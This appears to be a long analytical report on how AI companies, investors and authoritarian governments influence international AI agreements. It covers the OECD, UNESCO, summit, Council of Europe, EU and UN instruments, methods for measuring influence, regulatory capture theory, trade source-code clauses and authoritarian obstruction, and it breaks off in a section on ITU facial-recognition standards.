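# How companies, investors and authoritarian governments influence international agreements on AI

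## The agreements on AI and how influence on them is measured

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are texts in which governments jointly set out how people may build, sell and use AI systems. They range from one-page declarations to a treaty and, in the European Union, a law with fines. Nearly all date from 2019 or later. Most are voluntary, and the binding ones leave out large areas, such as military use, or have been slow to take effect.

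Observers disagree about why international agreements on AI were weakened. Some blame AI companies and their lobbyists, some blame authoritarian governments, and some think states of every kind weakened the texts for their own reasons. Others, in industry and outside it, think companies' involvement has improved the rules. These explanations concern particular texts and particular stages of their development, so this section describes the texts first.

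### The main instruments

| Instrument | Who takes part | Does it bind? | Decision procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | Members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, mostly rich countries, plus others that choose to join | No | Consensus of the members |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | Member states of the UN's education, science and culture agency | No | General Conference of all members, by consensus |
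| AI summits: Bletchley (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025), New Delhi (2026) | Governments the host invites; companies, researchers and civil society attend | No | Each government chooses whether to join the closing declaration |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (2024) | 46 member states, the EU and 11 other states negotiated it | Yes, for those that ratify, once in force | A committee drafts, ministers adopt, each state signs and ratifies |
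| EU AI Act (2024) | EU institutions and 27 member states | Yes, directly on companies and public bodies | Majority in the European Parliament and a weighted majority of governments |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | 40 experts on the panel; all 193 UN members in the dialogue | No | General Assembly resolution, by consensus |
| Autonomous weapons talks (since 2014) | 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Not so far | Consensus: one objection blocks |
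| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission | No | Each leader chooses whether to sign |

The voluntary texts have the widest membership. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who helped negotiate a 2024 UN agreement on digital technology, told Goldberg, host of the podcast *Global Dispatches*, that more states have accepted UNESCO's recommendation than any other set of AI principles. The summits are less formal. UNRIC's *Secretary-General*, a UN notice from the time, says that governments met leading AI companies, civil society groups and researchers at Bletchley Park in England. Companies attend the summits, but governments issue the closing declarations. By contrast, 11 "AI leaders" signed the Paris Call of November 2026 alongside 18 heads of state and government, according to the French president, Emmanuel Macron, whose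 statement was reported in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the first binding treaty on AI. Its members negotiated for two years with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The AI news site Data Phoenix reported that 68 representatives of civil society, universities, industry and international organisations also took part.

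The UN's scientific panel assesses evidence and its Global Dialogue gives governments a place to discuss it, but neither makes rules. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that governments can first review the panel's and the dialogue's powers in 2027 or 2028.

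Two newer appeals ask for more. In President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the 22 leaders ask companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model, governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and verify compliance. The declaration does not make the testing legally binding. It also creates no agency and sets no technical thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out.

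UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the other appeal on 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados. He asked member states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with "independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). dpa-AFX reported that at the close he told reporters the summit was calling on states "to begin discussions" on such a framework. The second request is much weaker, since a government could satisfy it by attending a meeting. Guterres has no vote on the framework and leaves office at the end of December. He had raised the same framework at the General Assembly in September, where President Donald Trump said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *World leaders call for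 stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

### Where a text can lose force

An agreement passes through seven stages: setting the agenda, choosing the forum, choosing the decision rule, drafting, signing, ratifying and applying it nationally. Opponents of a rule can try to weaken it at any stage, and the later stages get much less publicity.

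A topic has to be put up for negotiation before it can enter an agreement. Autonomous weapons reached the UN in 2013 because Christof Heyns, an independent expert reporting to the Human Rights Council, raised them as a question of unlawful killing. Dwan told Goldberg that developing countries resisted the topic of safety during the 2024 digital negotiations, some of them suspecting that richer states would use "safety" as a reason to deny them the technology. Companies can also influence the agenda. Stokel-Walker noted that the UN's telecommunication agency launched a commission on AI in July 2026 with more than 40 founding members, including people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

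The choice of forum determines who takes part in the negotiations. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argue that like-minded allies can reach the deepest agreements, while bodies with broad membership can agree on less. But Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, object that the OECD principles and the EU's law, which come from smaller forums, are gaining influence without the participation of most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. A state that expects to lose in one forum can press for another, and so can supporters of strict rules. InfoCom's Greek-language report *ΟΗΕ* (2026) notes that after the weapons talks of November 2026, some observers and former officers said governments should prepare for a process outside the UN framework. Such a process could produce a stronger text, though the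 main arms producers might well stay away.

Under a consensus rule, a text passes only if no participating state objects. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, uses this rule, so any one of 128 governments can stop a proposal. The rule also affects proposals before anyone objects, because drafters leave out whatever they expect some state to refuse.

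The General Assembly can vote instead. In August 2025, on the same day it created the AI panel and dialogue by consensus, it adopted a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics by 114 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions. The United States cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Under the Geneva rule, that single objection would have stopped the text. However, Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind the states that vote for them.

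The losses are easiest to see in drafting. In Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed launching negotiations on autonomous weapons. The talks ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without a commitment to make it binding, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story. InfoCom reported that negotiators spent hours of the last night on a few words and finished after four in the morning. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure had forced the chair to cancel several formal meetings earlier that week. This left less time to discuss the substance. Drafters can also add a carve-out, a clause that exempts an activity or a kind of actor from the agreement. The usual carve-outs in AI texts cover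 defence and national security.

Signing a treaty commits a government to little. It signals support and, under the general law of treaties, obliges the government not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but full obligations begin only with ratification, the formal step by which a state becomes a party. The Council of Europe's AI treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. It opened for signature in September 2024 and had 19 signatories by January 2026, according to the Center for Eurasian Studies' *Armenia Signs the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September 2026 it was still not in force, and only the EU had ratified it, according to Portfolio's Hungarian-language article *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026).

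The EU itself took twenty months, from 5 September 2024 to 15 May 2026, according to the dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Some of the delay is routine, since parliaments and ministries must check a treaty against domestic law. Portfolio suggests a more political reason as well. Once the treaty takes effect, a conference of its parties will interpret it and monitor how states carry it out. A government that would prefer to avoid this scrutiny can sign the treaty and then wait, without opposing it in public.

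States that ratify a treaty still have some freedom in how they apply it at home. The Council of Europe treaty lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. When Ukraine signed in May 2025, it declared that it would take "other appropriate measures" for them, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Ukrainian law will determine how strict those measures are.

### Lobbying, capture and obstruction

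In this report, lobbying means any communication meant to change what officials decide, whether or not anyone pays for it or discloses it. This includes public statements made by invitation. For example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was due to brief the UN Security Council on AI in September 2026. If he recommended a policy there, that counts as lobbying.

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. Lobbying can lead to capture, but companies may lobby hard and still lose. They may also get their way without lobbying, because governments depend on their investment, technology or taxes and avoid proposals that might drive them away. Political scientists call this kind of influence structural power.

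Obstruction is an act that prevents, delays or weakens a provision that negotiators would otherwise have agreed to. Whether they would have agreed to it matters most and is the hardest part to establish. A state has not obstructed an agreement if it votes against a text that passes anyway, or if it objects to a clause that other states would have removed regardless.

A non-democratic actor is one that shapes an agreement without answering to voters for it. There are three kinds:

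- An authoritarian government is one that voters did not choose in free and fair elections. Indices such as V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, publish yearly classifications.
- A company answers to its owners, its customers and the courts.
- An investor, or financier, is a person or fund whose money backs AI companies or political campaigns about AI. Venture capital firms belong here, and so do state investment funds.

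The categories overlap, since an investment fund owned by a ruling monarchy is both an investor and an arm of an authoritarian government. Calling a government authoritarian is also not a judgment of its conduct. Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, none of which V-Dem classes as a democracy, signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI. The United States, Britain, France and China were not among the signatories at its launch.

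### Three ways to measure influence

An actor has influence on a text if the text would have been different without that actor. Researchers cannot observe that alternative text, so they use indirect methods to measure influence.

The most common method of measuring influence is preference attainment, which measures how close the final text is to what an actor asked for. Researchers choose a disputed provision, place the draft, the final text and every actor's stated position on one scale, and compare the distances between them.

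Take an invented case. The scale of strictness runs from 0, meaning no duties at all, to 100, the heaviest duties anyone has proposed. The draft stands at 70, a company wants 20, and the final text is 50. The text could have moved 50 points to reach the company's position, and it moved 20:

(70 − 50) ÷ (70 − 20) = 20 ÷ 50 = 40%

So the text moved 40% of the way towards the company's position. Suppose a powerful government also wanted 20. The same calculation would give the government 40% too, and the figures don't show who moved the text. The government may have moved it alone while officials left the company's letters unread, in which case political scientists would call the company lucky. The company may have persuaded the government beforehand, so that the government's position was itself a result of lobbying. Or both may have pushed for the change when neither would have succeeded alone.

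The score can also understate influence. If a parliament wants to raise the draft from 70 to 90 and the company's campaign stops it, the text stays at 70 and the company scores zero, although it has kept the rule 20 points looser than it would have been. Bluffing distorts the score too. If the text moves from 70 to 50, a company that demanded 0 but would have been content with 50 scores 29% against its stated demand and 100% against its real one. And the draft may already reflect structural power, if officials would have written 90 but feared losing investment.

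Scoring many provisions at once helps with some of these problems. If a text moves towards the company's position even on points where the government was indifferent or opposed, luck is a poor explanation for the change.

In process tracing, researchers follow drafts, meetings and testimony step by step to find what caused a text to change. In the invented case, they would look for when the figure changed from 70 to 50. If the government tabled the new figure in March and the company first contacted anyone in May, the company did not cause that change. If the new clause repeats a sentence from a company memorandum that no government had used before, the case for the company's influence is much stronger. The method needs documents, which EU institutions often have to release but diplomats usually do not, and late-night bargaining over a few words leaves little written record.

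Researchers can also ask the participants, in interviews or surveys, who mattered. Participants know things that no archive holds, but they also have reasons to distort their answers. A lobbyist may claim credit to impress clients, and an official may deny having listened to a lobbyist. Participants can also disagree about the outcome. The Swiss chair of the Geneva weapons talks called it an important achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wants new law told reporters it was disappointing, though it could have been much worse, as InfoCom recorded. Asking people on several sides and checking their answers against dated documents gives a sounder result than any of the three methods alone.

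### Four explanations and what divides them

According to the capture position, AI companies have so much money, expertise and access that governments end up writing the rules those companies want. Okolo and Raji make the related argument that firms such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu in practice set the standards for everyone else.

The second position is that authoritarian governments use consensus rules and procedural objections to block or weaken limits that most other states would accept.

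The third is that states, whatever their form of government, weaken agreements that threaten their military or economic advantage. This fits the finding in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) that states keep the decisive say from agenda-setting to implementation, however many companies take part.

Defenders of industry's role argue that companies have knowledge governments lack, so rules made with them work better. Oweke's complaint to Stokel-Walker fits this view. He said that technology companies call for international action and then fail to show up in any meaningful way when the UN discusses it.

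Supporters of the capture position and defenders of industry can agree on every measurement of influence. Both accept that companies change the texts of agreements, but they disagree about whether the public gains or loses as a result, and scores of preference attainment can't settle that. The capture and state rivalry explanations differ over where a government's position comes from. If a ministry opposes a rule because a company persuaded it to, a voting record will show the government's opposition but not the company's role in it. Distinguishing authoritarian obstruction from state rivalry requires comparing governments with similar interests but different political systems, for example by checking whether a democracy with a large arms industry behaves differently from an autocracy with one.

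## The case that companies have captured the rules

Supporters of the capture position start from an old puzzle about democracy. Voters far outnumber the owners and managers of any industry, yet industries often win policies that harm the public. The American economists Mancur Olson, in 1965, and George Stigler, in 1971, offered an explanation, and much of the later writing on regulatory capture builds on it.

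### Why a few firms can outweigh billions of people

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) argues that people who share an interest will not necessarily act on it, even if all of them are rational and all would gain. Anyone who benefits from a new rule benefits whether or not they helped to win it, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding. The temptation is weaker in a small group, because each member's share of the gain may be large enough to justify acting alone. Olson's dictionary entry on the same theory, *Collective action* (2008), notes that each member gets a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten identical members, but only a millionth in a group of a million.

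Take an invented case. An international rule on AI would cost five firms $2 billion each and would be worth $3 to each of the world's 8 billion people. The firms lose $10 billion and the public gains $24 billion, so the rule leaves the world $14 billion better off. Now suppose that a lobbying campaign costing $50 million would raise the chance of defeating the rule by 10 percentage points. To a single firm the campaign is worth:

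10% × $2 billion = $200 million

That is four times the cost, so one firm would pay for the whole campaign even if the other four gave nothing. An equally effective campaign for the rule would be worth 30 cents to each member of the public and would cost each less than one cent. But no single person's contribution decides whether the campaign happens, so each does better by keeping the money, and most would never hear of the rule.

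The number of firms matters as much as the size of the loss. If the same $10 billion loss were spread across 1,000 firms, at $10 million each, the campaign would be worth only $1 million to each firm, and none would pay for it alone. A handful of companies make the most advanced AI models, so the industry is much closer to the first case than to this one.

Stigler built on Olson's point that small groups of producers organise more easily, according to ProMarket (2021), a magazine from the University of Chicago centre named after him. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler claimed that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. An industry can help a political party get the votes and resources it needs. If a politician refuses favours to ten large industries, all ten will back a rival, while voters will hardly notice the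 small cost that each refusal saved them.

His best illustration is from the early 1930s, when American railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the trains.

Stigler's statistics were less convincing than his examples. He tested whether larger and more urban occupations, such as barbers and vets, got state licensing earlier, but more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he himself called the results "not robust". A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket also faults him for overclaiming in his most famous line. Olson was more cautious. He thought a single industry has outsized power over questions that mainly concern that industry, but business as a whole has no such advantage on broad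 national questions, where it faces unions and other organised groups. If he was right, AI companies should win most often on technical clauses that few outsiders follow, and less often as AI becomes an issue that ordinary voters care about.

The theory also leaves open whether companies will push for stricter or weaker rules. Stigler expected firms to seek rules that keep out new competitors, so a strict licensing scheme for AI could result from capture just as a weak one could. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites both economists to argue against new technology laws, on the ground that companies like Google and Facebook would end up shaping them.

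### Who lobbies on AI, and how

The theory predicts that industry will lobby far more than the public, and the available counts fit that prediction. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, a study of AI in developing economies, reports that the number of American firms lobbying on AI-related issues almost doubled from 2019 to 2025, while lobbying on immigration hardly changed. It also includes a count by a group of journalists led by the Centro Latinoamericano de Investigación Periodística, who documented nearly 3,000 lobbying actions in several economies between 2012 and 2025, with a rapid rise in Latin America.

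Both figures are less precise than they seem. For the American one, the World Bank combined lobbying on science and technology, computing, and manufacturing, and counted a firm once for each issue it lobbied on. The total could therefore include a furniture maker that lobbied on factory rules, and could count a chip company three times. The journalists' count begins in 2012, long before most governments had considered any rules on AI.

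*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% from 2022 to 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of those active in 2023. A think-tank executive in Europe told the researchers that 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry.

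Wei and colleagues' study consists mainly of 17 interviews from January and February 2024 with people who worked in or around the US Congress, at universities, and at think tanks and advocacy groups, including a few in Europe. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The study defined capture as industry influence bringing about a policy that goes against the public interest. This excludes bad laws that legislators wrote without any help from companies, as well as good laws that companies lobbied for.

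The outcomes that could count as capture fall under three headings:

- The content of a policy, for example rules too weak to protect anyone, or so costly to follow that only the largest firms can.
- Enforcement, for example exceptions for particular companies.
- Institutions, for example a regulator with too little money to act, or a weak national law that overrides stricter state laws.

Most of the experts were worried that rules would be weak or absent. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them said barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars.

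Experts named agenda-setting most often as a channel of influence, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Companies tell officials that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China, or they steer policy discussions into engineering details that outsiders can't follow. Advocacy, meaning direct contact with officials, came up in 13 interviews. Experts in ten named academic capture, in which companies influence researchers, often through funding or access to computing power, and the researchers then influence policy. Experts in nine named what Wei and colleagues call information management, in which companies know far more about their systems than officials do and choose what to disclose. The prestige of technology executives and influence through the media each came up in seven interviews, and donations in only four.

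Despite this, most of the experts did not think that companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. When asked what regulation should achieve, they gave 14 different answers between them, and preventing harm was the only goal that most of them named. Without agreement on what the public interest is, careful observers can disagree about whether a weak rule counts as capture.

### Twenty-seven tactics in a hundred news articles

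Two years later, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reached a much harsher verdict in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They use "Big AI" for the few companies that build and deploy AI on a large scale, including Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They describe governments as complicit in these companies' influence and urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency. They drew on earlier research and months of weekly discussions of the news to identify 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories.

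| Category | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political contributions |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials who move to companies they oversaw, or who own shares in them |
| Market influence | 4 | Setting technical standards without outsiders, organising small firms to oppose a rule |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Ignoring or misreading existing law, retaliating against whistleblowers |
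| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Funding research, playing down harms, governments repeating industry's framing |

Two team members then separately read each of 100 news articles, marked every mechanism they saw and settled their differences in discussion. They identified 249 instances, and the most common categories were influence on knowledge and debate, and elusion of law. In 49 of the articles, they also found a narrative that justified the companies' position. The most common narrative, found in 16% of all articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15%, followed by appeals to the national interest, and then by arguments about competitiveness in 12%.

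The team drew 25 of the 100 articles at random from a collection of articles about capture that its members had put together. The other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around the first three AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. Moves between government and industry, often called the revolving door, appeared in 24% and 5%. A figure for all 100 articles therefore depends heavily on how many came from the team's own collection.

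The Reuters stories are better evidence, and the team still found at least one mechanism in 64 of the 75. But these were not a random sample of AI news either. The first filter kept only stories with a word such as "openai", "ceo", "antitrust" or "regulat" in the title, which favours stories about companies in conflict with the authorities. The use of news stories can also explain the low figure for lobbying, since lobbyists mostly work in private and a count of stories will miss most of what they do.

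The categories are a harder problem. The total includes companies that broke privacy law, though breaking a rule is different from shaping one. A minister who repeats an industry argument may be under industry's influence or may simply find the argument persuasive. Readers will disagree about cases like these, as the two coders did. Before their discussions, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles, some of the same mechanisms in 44, and none of the same in 35.

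Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and that their results do not show whether the mechanisms they list changed any regulation. The list helps investigators decide where to look, but it gives much less support to the claim of an emergency, which needs evidence about outcomes.

### Influence without a lobbyist

The capture argument also includes structural power, which counts of lobbying can't measure. For example, a small country's hospitals and tax office might run on one foreign company's cloud service while its government considers a law requiring AI companies to submit to outside testing. Moving the hospitals to another supplier would take years, and ministers also hope the company will build a data centre. They can see the risk of upsetting the company without hearing from it, so they weaken the draft before anyone outside the government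 reads it.

The World Bank describes this mechanism in its chapter on political power. Because changing suppliers is so expensive, the possibility that a firm will cut back or leave is credible even if it makes no threat. Officials may also depend on the companies they regulate to explain what the technology can do. Birhane and colleagues left most of this out of their figures because they decided during coding to count economic pressure on a government only if a company made an explicit threat.

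Companies also depend on governments, however. Governments can control exports, close their markets, set conditions for public contracts or buy stakes in companies, as the World Bank also notes. A company loses far less by leaving a small market than by leaving the United States or the EU, so structural power should weaken rules most in countries with few alternatives. It explains weak agreements among the largest economies less well, unless those governments fear losing companies to one another.

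Companies can also make a rule look unnecessary. Critics call it ethics washing when a company pretends to protect safety or ethics but does nothing meaningful about it, or works against it. A published promise gives governments a reason to wait, and if they legislate later, they may model the law on the company's own practice. Experts told Wei and colleagues that this was happening with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to a model's capabilities, and with the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023.

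Wei and colleagues point out that self-regulation can often do good, and a voluntary promise is not ethics washing if the company keeps it. A critic who accuses a company of ethics washing has to show that its conduct differs from its words. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation of general-purpose AI in public are much less supportive in private. Even this difference may not be ethics washing, since a company can sincerely want a law and still object to a particular bill.

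### Trade agreements that limit regulation

Companies might weaken an agreement on AI, but they can also gain from a strong agreement on something else if it stops governments from regulating. The main example is a software clause in the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, which Americans call USMCA and Canadians call CUSMA.

Article 19.16 of the *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, published by Global Affairs Canada, bars each member government from demanding access to the source code of software owned by someone from either of the other two countries, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for the software's import, distribution, sale or use. Source code is the instructions that programmers write. The agreement defines an algorithm broadly, as any defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result. However, a regulator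 or court may require a company to hand over code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks.

Suppose Canada wanted an independent auditor to inspect the code of every AI hiring tool before it went on sale. For an American tool, that would make access to the code a condition of sale, which the article forbids. Canada could answer that each audit is a specific examination. But the exception covers making code available to a regulatory body, and a private auditor is not one. The word "specific" also suggests individual cases rather than a check on every product. A trade panel could decide either way. Canada might then drop the plan to avoid a dispute, even if no company had complained.

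Irion (2022), a legal scholar, analysed source-code clauses in detail and argued that they can limit a government's ability to require independent scrutiny of algorithms. The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) describes them as a controversial part of recent trade agreements that makes AI systems harder to audit, and proposes revising them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, calls it a delusion that the clause stops governments from reviewing code, and points to the exception.

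The Chamber is right about investigations after something has gone wrong. The scholars have the stronger argument on routine checks before sale, especially checks by outsiders. However, a witness told Canada's trade committee, in a hearing recorded on openparliament.ca, that nobody had yet tested the clause. Some campaigners exaggerate the clause's reach. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Tech Firms Seek to Hijack Biden's Indo-Pacific Economic Framework (IPEF) Negotiations* warned that the digital trade rules industry wanted would thwart testing before release, independent evaluation, impact assessments and monitoring. But testers can learn a great deal from a system's behavior without seeing its code. Article 19.16 also doesn't mention model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which matter more than the code for many questions about a modern AI system.

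The clause has served as a model elsewhere. The USMCA provisions and the rules of a Pacific trade agreement became the most detailed proposals in World Trade Organization (WTO) talks on digital trade, according to *Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions to the WTO's Digital Trade Negotiations*.

Companies clearly like USMCA's source-code clause. BSA, an association of software companies, praised the agreement because it "protects source code and algorithms". As the three countries reviewed the agreement, nearly every major industry group asked the US trade representative to keep the whole digital chapter, according to the campaign group Public Citizen in *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Review*. In July 2026 the Washington think tank ITIF listed source-code protection among the chapter's most important commitments in *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago*.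 These statements are good evidence that companies want to keep the clause, but weaker evidence that they put it there.

### Do the tactics work?

The main objection to the claim that companies have captured the rules is that listing their tactics does not show that the tactics worked. Companies may lobby hard because they are losing, and officials can meet with lobbyists without being persuaded.

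The later history of the source-code clause shows that companies with access to trade officials did not always get the rules they wanted. A report from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren quotes emails from 2021 and 2022 in which the US trade representative and her staff kept up friendly contact with two former deputy trade representatives, who by then worked for Amazon and Google. Yet in October 2023 the same trade representative's office dropped its demand for source-code and data-flow rules at the WTO. The office said that Congress needed room to regulate AI and large technology firms, according to an opinion article in The Japan Times (2024) whose author thought the decision a serious mistake.

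The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for some of the world's richest companies, blamed the decision on Rethink Trade, a small campaign group that it accused of directing American policy. The Chamber was in effect claiming that the group had captured the regulator. Such defeats are surprising under Olson's theory, though not impossible. The loss was limited, since the USMCA clause stayed in force.

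Supporters of the capture position can reply that visible defeats like this are unusual. If agenda-setting and structural power work, the strictest proposals never reach a draft, so there is no public fight to record. That may well be true, but it makes the position hard to test. If a weak rule is taken as evidence that companies wanted freedom, and a strict one as evidence that they wanted to shut out competitors, every possible rule confirms the theory. A fair test has to establish what companies asked for before the outcome is known and count the cases in which they lost.

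Anyone claiming capture also has to consider whether governments would have done the same thing without the companies. The US trade representative's office, in *The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement Fact Sheet*, presented protection against forced disclosure of source code as a gain for the country. The United States exports a great deal of software, so an American negotiator could want that protection without hearing from any company. Only process tracing could settle whether companies persuaded the negotiators, and it would require the negotiators' drafts and correspondence from before anyone first proposed the clause.

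## The case that authoritarian governments obstruct agreements

Companies can change an agreement only through governments, and governments differ in whom they have to please. An elected leader who breaks a popular agreement may lose the next election. An authoritarian leader has less to fear from voters and more from a rival or an uprising. Scholars have long argued about whether this difference affects the treaties governments sign. Most of their evidence comes from trade and crime, since there are too few agreements on AI to analyze statistically.

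### Why elected leaders might sign more agreements

*Why Democracies Cooperate More* (Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff, 2002) presents a mathematical model in which democratic and autocratic leaders want high tariffs equally, because protected industries reward the politicians who protect them. Voters prefer lower tariffs but can't easily observe them. When imported goods become expensive, voters may not know whether the government raised tariffs or world prices rose, so they may vote out a leader for a price rise that no government could prevent.

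A trade agreement eases this problem because it is "both a promise and an alarm". The leader promises lower tariffs, and a foreign government or an international body complains publicly if the leader cheats. Voters are more likely to hear about that complaint than about a change in a tariff schedule. If prices rise and nobody complains, voters have a reason to blame the world market and keep the leader. An autocrat who would stay in office whatever voters thought gains little from reassuring them, so has less reason to give up the tariffs.

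Mansfield and colleagues tested this on pairs of countries from 1951 to 1992, scoring each government on a 21-point scale from full autocracy to full democracy. They controlled for market size, distance, alliances, colonial ties and several other factors. Two full democracies had a 0.57% chance of forming a trade agreement in a given year, compared with 0.28% for a democracy and an autocracy, and 0.13% for two autocracies. The democratic pair was about four times as likely to sign as the autocratic pair, or about three times as likely under a simpler measure of democracy.

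*Political Regimes and International Trade* (Dai 2002) challenged an earlier paper by the same three scholars. Dai found that two democracies may or may not agree on lower trade barriers than a democracy and an autocracy, depending on what their decision makers want, so democratic institutions alone don't guarantee more cooperation. This objection matters for AI because the 2002 model assumes that voters want lower tariffs than their leaders do and does not cover the opposite case. Voters also notice tariffs in the price of sugar, but few would notice if a government stopped enforcing safety tests on AI models, and most of the AI agreements have no monitoring body that could alert them.

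### Treaties that help governments stay in power

The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg, in *Authoritarian International Law?* (2020), applied similar reasoning to treaties in general. All leaders want to keep office, he argues, but a dictator who loses it may also lose his fortune, his freedom or his life, whereas a defeated prime minister goes into opposition. Authoritarian leaders therefore avoid commitments whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a court that could embarrass the government or a public report that its opponents could use. They welcome cooperation that helps them deal with those opponents. Ginsburg expects them to prefer shallow, flexible treaties that settle disputes by negotiation instead of in court and require unanimity instead of majority votes.

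Much of this is defensive and would suit any state that guards its independence. Ginsburg uses "authoritarian international law" more narrowly, to mean rules, practices and rhetoric designed to extend the survival and reach of authoritarian rule. His main example is the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic group that China, Russia and several Central Asian states founded. Many extradition treaties let a state refuse to hand over someone wanted for a political offence. Some remove that protection for any crime that a wider treaty obliges both states to prosecute or extradite. The group's members then wrote treaties that created this obligation for "separatism" and "extremism", defined vaguely enough to cover many political opponents. After a riot in the Chinese city of Urumqi in 2009, Kyrgyzstan detained protest organisers, and Kazakhstan and Russia extradited suspects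 and dissidents to China.

Ginsburg also counted 9,012 treaties between pairs of countries from 1949 to 2017. Of these, 64% were between two democracies, 34% between a democracy and an autocracy, and 2% between two autocracies. But the treaties come from a UN register, and governments differ in how many they submit. China registered none until 1985, fourteen years after it joined the UN, so the count probably exaggerates the gap between democracies and autocracies. A government that signs few treaties is also not obstructing agreements, since other governments can usually go ahead without it.

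His comparison of the founding charters of international organisations fits the theory less well. Of the organisations with mostly autocratic members, 67% had a system for settling disputes, compared with 50% of the democratic ones. Courts were rarer only in the most authoritarian group, where 19% of organisations had one, compared with 30% of the democratic organisations.

### Weakening an agreement without a veto

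A government that dislikes oversight seldom needs to block a whole agreement. It can use up time with procedural objections, as Russia did at the weapons talks of November 2026. It can also ask for a clause on sovereignty and non-interference, principles that few states would vote against because the UN Charter already contains them. The government can later cite the clause as a legal reason to turn away an inspector or dismiss a critical report as interference.

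Under China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, countries that provide AI products abroad should respect other states' sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws" (quoted in Daugirdas, *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, 2026). For a company selling a chatbot in an authoritarian country, those laws would include censorship laws.

Keeping civil society out also weakens oversight, because delegates then hear about a country's conduct mainly from its own government. Daugirdas cites a study that found the best predictor of an international organisation's openness to private actors was how democratic its members were. Autocracies fear that opposition groups will use such access to criticise them from abroad. But a vote to exclude campaigners is weak evidence of an authoritarian motive, because developing countries have been wary too, whatever their form of government. They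 expect rich Western organisations to drown them out. Developing states led the push for rules on private actors at the World Health Organization after the Gates Foundation had become its second-largest contributor.

Governments can also make reviews of their conduct optional, forbid speakers to name particular countries, or move a topic to a forum where only states may speak. Opponents of oversight tried all three in the cybercrime negotiations. Government influence is harder to see in technical standards.

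### Facial recognition at the International Telecommunication Union

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, publishes technical standards so that equipment from different makers works together. Companies can join it and propose standards, but few human rights groups take part. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported, citing leaked documents, that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the Chinese companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles.

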